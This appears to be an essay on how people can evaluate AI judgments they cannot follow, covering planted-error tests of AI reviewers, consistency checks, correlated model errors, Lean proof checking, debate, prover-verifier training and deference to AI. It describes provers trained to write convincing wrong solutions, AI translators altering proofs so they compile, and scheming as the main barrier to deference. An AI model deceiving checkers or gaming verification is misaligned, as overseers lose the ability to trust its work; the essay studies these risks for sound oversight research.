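An overseer who has too few cases with known answers can create more by putting errors into good work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, by changing some passages and deleting others. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Litvak had removed from one paper the account of what the authors had registered in advance and their statement that they had reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked, but no system raised this possibility. This is a worrying weakness in a reviewer of safety cases, because a safety case can fail when nobody has run a necessary test. A company could check for this weakness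 by removing all mention of one important test from a safety case that its researchers consider strong and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026). The best AI review system they tested caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. In an earlier benchmark, *FLAWS* (2025), no model located even half of the errors planted in papers outside machine learning. AI reviewers have probably improved since, but the benchmarks used different errors, so their scores are not directly comparable.

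A reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted flaw. GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, found 71 errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct. When Nguyen and colleagues offered a review tool to the public, users liked its comments more often than they disliked them, but their most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. A company should therefore mix undamaged safety cases with the damaged ones and count how many of each the reviewer rejects. Some apparent false alarms may turn out to be real flaws, because the company cannot be certain that the undamaged cases are sound.

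An AI system that catches 71% of planted errors may catch a different share of real ones. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in published papers, so the kinds that AI systems miss could be the most common or the most important. People can also plant only the errors they think of. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a body of research while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. This might produce errors that no person would have invented, but it would still miss any that neither the people nor the AI systems could recognise as errors.

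### Consistency checks

Sometimes an overseer can tell that a judge has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. They ask a model separately about related cases whose answers must fit together in a known way, then check whether they do. In chess, for example, rotating the board doesn't change the value of a position that has no pawns and where castling is impossible. If an engine rates the two boards differently, a beginner can see that at least one rating must be wrong. The superhuman engine Leela rates positions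 from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5.

The method also works on judgments that people dispute. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases the model refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. A company could similarly add a failed test to a safety case and see whether its AI reviewer becomes more favourable. It could also reorder the chapters and see whether the reviewer's verdict changes. The models in TASTE failed a similar check because their preferences changed with the order of the proposals.

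A judge can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. A reviewer that put the risk at 1% for every model would never contradict itself when someone reworded a safety case. Still, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared AI forecasters on questions whose answers later became known, and the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For some checks, the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent did not improve its accuracy. Consistency is therefore useful evidence about a judge only if its developers have not tried to improve its consistency directly.

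### Agreement among models

Nine judges who are each right 80% of the time will reach a correct majority verdict about 98% of the time if their errors are independent. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

AI judges are closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

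Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Some sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent judges.

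A majority vote of models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Progress in AI may not reduce these shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

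Choosing models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But both models accepted 8.9% of the false statements in pairs from different families, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixing families made the result slightly worse. How often two judges accept the same false statement also depends on how often each is wrong, so a judge's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

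Gorbett and colleagues also used consistency checks to look for shared errors. For example, they asked models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. But if they accept only the false one, their answers look like agreement on the truth. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in ten such pairs, and both also accept the true one in six of those ten. The check reveals the six shared mistakes and misses the other four. The more consistent the models are, the fewer of their shared mistakes the check can reveal.

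Using several models helped much more in the tests with planted flaws, where together they found 93 errors and the best one alone found 71. A vote counts a flaw only if most of the models notice it, but if the overseer collects every objection, only one model has to notice the flaw, and a person can then check whether it is real. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which. An overseer with several AI reviewers should therefore read their objections to a safety case before counting how many approve it. This doesn't help if the overseer cannot follow the decisive objection.

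### When the cases change

A judge with an excellent record on ordinary cases may still fail on unusual ones. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have a weakness that lets much weaker programs beat them. Millions of ordinary games had not exposed it, because ordinary opponents rarely create the positions in which these programs fail. In 2024, researchers led by Tom Tseng tried several ways of repairing the weakness. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence.

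Testers can find more failures by searching for them than by testing random cases. When Fluri and colleagues searched for positions where a strong version of the chess engine Leela was inconsistent, they found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as they did with random positions. A company should likewise have people try to get an unsound safety case past its AI reviewer. But if they fail, they may just not have searched long enough.

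A company can also exploit its reviewer's weaknesses by accident. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves only 1% of unsound safety cases. The company submits an unsound case, and each time the reviewer rejects it, the staff revise the text and resubmit it. If every version has an independent 1% chance of approval, the company has a 63% chance of getting one through within 100 attempts. It could happen sooner if the staff learn what the reviewer tends to approve. The reviewer's 99% success rate was measured on cases that nobody had rewritten to satisfy it, so it is weak evidence about whether the version it finally approves is sound.

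More capable models also create new kinds of cases. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a single new ability can undermine many results at once. If a model learned to influence how training changes it, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable. An AI reviewer that had learned to trust those papers would have had a good record until then.

### When the judge changes

A track record describes a particular version of a system. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who uses an AI system to diagnose a patient. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the doctor cannot find out why it changed.

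Updates also affect a system's users. Hatherley describes research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that users gradually learn when they can rely on a system. An update can make that knowledge wrong, so people and the system perform worse together until the users learn its new weaknesses.

The overseer may not know about an update. Litvak notes that AI companies sometimes change a model without changing the name customers use to request it, and that the two commercial review tools in the test displayed no version number. A newer version may not be better at a particular task. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 of Litvak's planted errors and the older Opus 4.6 found 59, although a gap this small could be chance.

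A team can protect itself by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every update. It can also plant new flaws and write new consistency checks whenever it needs them, but withheld answers are harder to replace. The new version's training data may include papers that the old version's did not, so a higher score could simply mean that the new version was trained on the answers. The team then needs even newer research, and there may be very little of it when a model has just come out.

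## Can people check a conclusion they cannot follow?

Updating an AI system can make its track record out of date, but it does not affect computer-checked proofs the system has already written. Mathematicians can accept such a proof without understanding it or trusting the system that wrote it. Computers cannot check research verdicts this way, so researchers have looked for other ways to let people check a system that knows more than they do.

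### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for months. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge published no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in steps so basic that a program can check each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the aim of such proofs is to remove expertise and persuasion from the process.

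A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checking programs, some written by outside developers, accepted the proof.

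A reader can accept the result without following the argument or believing that Claude is honest or good at mathematics. They do have to trust that the formal statement correctly states the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking programs work.

Either kind of trust can be misplaced. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warned in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that people should test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In a passage of his post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), he noted that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved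 more.

Even when a computer has checked a proof, the written version of the argument may also be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change its meaning to get the code to compile. They found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof. Anyone who studied the written proof was therefore reading an argument that the computer had not checked.

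The checking program can be wrong too. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. It also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes the checkers they have added since. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that the checker's method cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Both this checker and a version of it in another programming language accepted the Riemann proof.

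The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". This is true of most people who believe the Riemann proof, since they have not run the checks themselves. But they are trusting programs that anyone can run and the many people who ran them, not the judgment of the system that found the proof.

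### Why research verdicts have no such checker

To check a recommendation to switch experiments in Lean, a team would first have to turn "this experiment is worth running" into a formal statement. It could define an experiment's worth as the chance of success multiplied by the computing hours a success would save, minus the hours the experiment would use. Suppose the AI assistant estimates a 30% chance of success, a success would save 1,000 hours, and the experiment would use 200. The experiment is worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 200, or 100 hours. If the chance is really 15%, it is worth −50 hours. Lean could check the arithmetic in both cases, but the team wants to know whether the chance is 30% or 15%, and that doesn't follow from any definition.

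A verdict on a safety case is even harder to formalise. A proof would need a precise definition of what makes the model safe and assumptions about how people will use it, and researchers would have to judge whether both were right. Formal proofs can settle parts of a safety case, such as whether a piece of software can crash, but someone has to decide how much those parts matter.

### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue before a less knowledgeable judge. One model gives an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other disputes one of these claims, and the first has to defend it by breaking it down further. They continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

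*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that uses a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

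Debate works only if the opponent can find the false claim. In 2020, Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose a dishonest model says that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest model divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. If the opponent challenges a range that contains no factor, the dishonest model can defend its claim and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments like this also arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

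They therefore changed the opponent's job. In their version, a prover breaks the argument into claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat this with smaller claims, and a person judges the last one. The prover gains only by correctly identifying an error in the estimates, and it gains more for a larger error.

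If one of the ten ranges contains a factor and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still report that exactly one is false. Whichever claim the prover picks will be true nine times in ten, matching the estimate. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw, even if the estimator never finds it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can win on average. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows whether each claim it makes is true and if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on ten steps, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors never occur together, the argument has a 20% chance of failing. The conclusion that most studies support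 a drug is more stable. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be wrong before the majority was in doubt.

The method rejects even a correct argument when every available version of it is unstable. This is the safer mistake when deciding whether to release a model, but a company might have to reject a sound safety case because it depended on many uncertain steps. The reward for honesty can also be very small. If ρ measures how unstable the argument is and *d* is how many levels deep it goes, an honest prover can count on an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, which would be a weak signal in training. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused a mistake in its main theorem that three of the authors later found and corrected.

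### Training models to write checkable solutions

A developer can instead train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tested this approach on school mathematics problems with known answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model only to get the answers right. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the training.

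They then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, and the process repeats.

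As training continued, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly, although no person had taken part in the training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those the prover wrote at the start, and many more of them were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

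The training also produced a model that was good at deceiving people. Its sneaky solutions contained subtler mistakes in later rounds, and people caught fewer of them, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

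The method's main weakness for research judgment is that it needs known answers. These ensure that the helpful prover gets no reward for a convincing mistake, whereas the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval could be rewarded for one. A team could train an assistant to write clearer predictions by using past experiments, whose results are known. To train a reviewer of safety cases, a company would need many cases whose correct verdict it already knew. Without them, it might only train the reviewer to be convincing.

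### Giving people the missing knowledge

Christiano proposed another approach, now called imitative generalisation, in *Learning the Prior* (2020). The model writes down background knowledge that people can use to predict results, instead of predicting them itself.

Suppose a team has the results of 100 past experiments. A model writes a set of notes, such as "gains in the first hour of training usually disappear". People judge how plausible the notes are, then use them to predict the 100 results. Training looks for the notes with the highest score:

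score = P(notes) × P(result 1 | notes) × P(result 2 | notes) × … × P(result 100 | notes)

The first term is how plausible people find the notes, and the others are the probabilities that people, after reading them, give to what actually happened. Once training has found the best notes, people use them to predict the results of new experiments.

The plausibility term is meant to exclude patterns that fit old cases by accident. Suppose people using sensible notes give each actual result a probability of 70% on average, and people whose notes also say "experiments started on a Tuesday fail" give it 72%. Over 100 experiments, the second set of notes fits better by a factor of (0.72/0.70)^100, or about 17. The sensible notes still score higher if people consider them more than 17 times as plausible. Training a model only to fit the old results would not favor the sensible notes.

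Christiano proposed this idea without reporting an experiment. The notes might have to be far longer than anyone could read, so he suggested training models to imitate what people would conclude if they could use all of them, perhaps with help from a method such as debate. But the overseer would then have to trust those models. People might also reject true notes as implausible.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

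People may also be able to learn from a system that has never put its knowledge into words. AlphaZero taught itself chess without studying human games and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched it for ideas that grandmasters did not already know (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched these lists for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another AI model could learn from examples of it, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then made puzzles from positions that showed each remaining pattern clearly.

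Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the main lines it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen several moves later and still have the better position. After seeing these lines, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on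 this idea, but solved two of four new ones after studying it.

The study was small, with each player solving only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth player's improvement amounts to one puzzle. There was no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players learned to agree with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's results show that it is stronger than the players. But researchers who studied an AI system's choices between safety proposals in the same way could learn its mistakes too. A better test would be whether the researchers can predict the results of experiments, where results exist.

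### When checking makes people more confident in mistakes

Perhaps an overseer can simply research the system's claims. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this with 106 people. Each received 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, then did so again after reading GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right. They gave a final estimate after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

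The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people who each spent about 16 hours on research did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

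Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found more encouraging results in 2022. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the test of factual knowledge, people did best when they asked the model nothing, and wrong answers were more common in longer conversations. This suggests that people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, which probably contributed to the good results. The pattern did not appear on the study's other test, which used questions about long stories.

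A person who defers to a model only when unsure can score higher than the model without checking any of its answers. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those questions and on the rest. Together they get 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. But the person accepts all 21 of the model's mistakes on the other 70 questions. As the questions get harder, the person will know fewer of the answers and correct fewer of the model's mistakes. If nobody at the company can judge a safety case, this strategy is the same as always deferring.

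These results do not rule out better methods. The participants were not experts, GPT-4 is an old model, and Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate. They did run a preliminary experiment with 192 people, half of whom saw one argument for each answer. Those participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who only talked to the model and 75% for the model alone. Other studies have found that debate helps people more than a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method helped human judges more than showing them a leading model's own answer. An overseer should ask for this comparison, because a method that does no better adds work without making the verdict safer to act on.

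### What stays illegible

The Riemann proof shows that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. Until then, mathematicians can use the result but know little about which other problems the same ideas might solve. A research team deciding what to work on next would still have to rely on someone's taste.

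Debate can narrow a dispute to one small claim, but assessing that claim may still require judgment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this even when they agree on every fact. Breaking the argument down helps only if such questions are easier to judge than the original one, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they are. A system whose verdict depends on skill it cannot put into words also cannot break that verdict into claims it knows to be true, so it may lose the debate even though the verdict is right.

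Prover-verifier training makes a model's solution easier to check but does not show how the model found it. If a correct verdict has no short argument that a weaker checker could verify, the training gives the model no way to convince that checker.

Imitative generalisation would leave out whatever the model could not write down. A team could estimate how much was lost by comparing the model's accuracy in predicting the results of new experiments with that of people using the notes. If the people were right 70% of the time and the model 80%, the ten-point gap would come from knowledge that the notes lacked or that people could not use.

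Concept extraction might capture some of that knowledge, because people can learn it from examples. But the grandmasters studied moves and lines of play, not a stated rule, and may not be able to explain everything they learned. Similarly, a researcher who studied hundreds of an AI system's choices might acquire some of its taste and notice when one of its judgments looked wrong. Colleagues without the same training would then be asked to trust the researcher's unexplained judgment as well as the system's.

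## How should an overseer decide whether to act on a verdict?

An overseer may try every available check and still be unable to follow a verdict. They must then decide whether to act on it without being sure it is right. How sure they need to be depends on what they would gain if it is right and lose if it is wrong.

### The decision rule

Let *B* be the gain from acting on a correct verdict and *C* the loss from acting on a wrong one, each compared with not acting. If the verdict is right with probability *p*, acting on it brings an average gain of *pB* and an average loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when:

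*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* equals *C*, the verdict only has to be more likely right than wrong. If *C* is nine times *B*, the verdict has to be more than 90% likely to be right.

On the total evidence view, the overseer's own opinion also counts towards this probability. Suppose an AI judge is right 80% of the time and an overseer 70% of the time, on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent, only the AI is right in 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, of all cases, and only the overseer is right in 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. The AI is therefore right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, or 63%. Both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time.

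If *B* equals *C*, the overseer should act on the AI's verdict even when they disagree with it. If *C* is nine times *B*, the verdict must be at least 90% likely to be right. It is only 63% likely to be right when the overseer disagrees, which is far too low, and 90.3% when they agree, which is barely enough.

When the assistant recommends switching experiments, the possible gain and loss are about equal. Suppose a good switch saves 100 hours of computing and a bad one wastes 100. Following the assistant when the team would rather continue then saves 26 hours on average. A team that refuses to switch without a reason it can understand gives up that average saving at every such disagreement.

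The company needs less confidence in the AI reviewer to act on a rejection of the safety case than to act on an approval. Acting on a rejection means holding the model back, which prevents a disaster if the reviewer is right and causes an unnecessary delay if it is wrong. If the disaster would be nine times as bad as the delay, the rejection needs only a 10% chance of being right. The company should therefore hold the model back even if its researchers can find nothing wrong with the safety case. Acting on an approval means releasing the model, which risks the disaster to avoid the delay. The approval therefore needs a 90% chance of being right, so the company should not release the model over its researchers' objections.

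A ratio of nine is also low when the possible harm is a disaster. If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, an approval would have to be at least 99% likely to be right for the overseer to act on it, and these two judges cannot reach that level even when they agree.

These figures assume that half of all safety cases fail. If only one in ten fails, a rejection disputed by the researchers is right only 16% of the time, which still justifies a delay if the threshold for delaying is 10%. This reasoning does not apply to a reviewer that rejects nearly everything, because its rejections carry almost no information.

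### When the figures are uncertain

An overseer will rarely know the two accuracies exactly or be sure the errors are independent. The table keeps the overseer's accuracy at 70% and changes one assumption about the AI at a time.

| Assumption | AI is right when they disagree | Both are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, AI known to be right 80% of the time | 63% | 90% |
| Shared errors, so both are wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6% | 75% | 81% |
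| AI's whole record is four correct verdicts out of five | 52% | 85% |
| Even chance that the AI's record does not apply to this kind of case | 44% | 81% |

When the AI and the overseer tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, but the AI's verdict is stronger evidence when they disagree. If the AI is still right 80% of the time and shares more of its mistakes with the overseer, it makes fewer mistakes alone.

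Being right in four cases out of five does not justify estimating an AI's accuracy at 80%. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the five cases, the best estimate after them is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%. In the last row, the AI is right 80% of the time if its record applies and only guesses if it does not. Its accuracy then averages 65%, which is lower than the overseer's.

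If the stakes are equal, only the last row changes the decision, because the overseer should then follow their own view. If the threshold is 90%, agreement is no longer enough after any one of the three changes. A company deciding whether to release its most capable model probably faces all three problems. Its reviewer may have learned from its researchers, the company has few past safety cases with known outcomes, and the new model may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

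### Judging the work or its source

An overseer has no formula for how likely a track record is to apply to a new case, so they have to examine both the verdict and the system that gave it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, or look into the authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed the book.

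People usually consider both the work itself and who produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If the suspect were far more intelligent, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss deliberately hidden ones. The review is good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the employee is not hiding anything.

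An overseer can evaluate little of an illegible verdict directly, so most of the evidence has to come from the process that produced it. For AI systems, Carlsmith treats this as a question about generalisation. People can measure how well a system trained on easy problems does on harder ones, as Burns and colleagues did with chess puzzles. They can then use the result to predict how it will do on problems they cannot grade. Researchers can also look inside the system for signs of what it is trying to do.

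How much an overseer can rely on evaluating outputs depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds: work that aims to improve a number; normal science, where experiments or mathematics can test a claim; and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Conceptual research in this sense includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, which people have a poor record of agreeing on. It excludes Einstein's work on relativity, because observations could test it.

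Choosing between two experiments falls under either improving a number or normal science. A safety case draws on experiments, but Carlsmith regards it as partly conceptual because someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that AI systems could first automate the experimental part of alignment research, then use those experiments to improve how people evaluate the conceptual part. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. A method that works there might also help people judge alignment research that they cannot evaluate alone. But string theorists can check one another's mathematics, so success might not carry over to an argument about how an unfamiliar kind of AI will behave. An AI company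 would also need a safety case for its first automated researchers, and people would have to judge the conceptual parts of that case without the improved methods.

### What an AI system must be like before people defer to it

A company that hands most of its safety research to AI is in effect accepting thousands of verdicts in advance instead of deciding on each one. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out what this would require in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They define full deference as AI systems doing almost all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions.

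Their main requirement is that the systems must not be scheming, that is, hiding goals of their own while appearing to cooperate. The systems must also be competent at work that is very hard to check, and must apply their abilities to it as faithfully as they do to work that people can check. A system with no bad intentions could still lack the necessary competence.

Redwood Research suggests that a reasonable target is judgment that can compete with that of the best human experts, even where feedback is poor. The systems would have to sustain it through work that would take people decades. Redwood Research argues that this target is meaningful even though experts disagree about almost everything, because several prominent researchers with very different views would probably all have good enough judgment. Poor choices might make the work, say, five times slower without making it fail, but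 this is a guess, and it holds only if the systems can recover from most of their mistakes.

Deference can also be partial. Redwood Research describes a range between treating a system as a possible enemy and trusting it with everything, and a company can choose a different point for each task. People might let a system choose experiments but still make strategic decisions themselves. Redwood Research also recommends deferring to systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee.

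Before deferring to its AI systems, a company could run a long trial. If it planned to let them work alone for five months, it could first give them a one-month project. At 50 times human speed, they would do about four years of human work in that month. But people might need years to check that work, and Redwood Research considers this a bigger obstacle than the length of the trial.

A more practical test is to train several versions of a system with supervision of varying quality, for example by giving some supervisors less time. If the versions with worse supervision show much worse judgment, the system's skill probably depends on what its supervisors could check, and the company should expect it to do badly on questions nobody can check. If the quality of supervision makes little difference, there is more reason to think the skill will carry over to those questions.

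Whether to defer also depends on the alternatives, as Redwood Research emphasises. Suppose releasing a safe model gains 1 and releasing a dangerous one loses 9, so the company needs to be 90% sure the model is safe. Now suppose a reckless rival is catching up, so waiting would lose 3. Releasing a safe model is now 4 better than waiting and releasing a dangerous one is only 6 worse, so the threshold falls to 6/10, or 60%. The AI reviewer's approval, which implies a 63% chance that the model is safe, would now justify a release that the company's own researchers oppose, even though the reviewer is no more accurate than before. The calculation is correct, but a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much it would lose by waiting.

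Companies may also hand over control without deciding to. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a later plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, this is likely as people become too slow to follow the research, and a deliberate handover would be safer.

### Can people choose a judge of work they cannot judge?

The decision rule requires an estimate of how often the AI is right, and some researchers doubt that people could make one for alignment research. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares the overseer to a client in a comic video who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client cannot see that the request makes no sense, and so would be at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems, as a real expert.

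Wentworth expects the same difficulty when people try to reward a model for expert thinking, and adds that trial and error will not fix it because the client usually does not notice the failure. This objection is weak against the recommendation to switch experiments, because the team can count how often such recommendations succeed, but it is much stronger against the verdict on the safety case.

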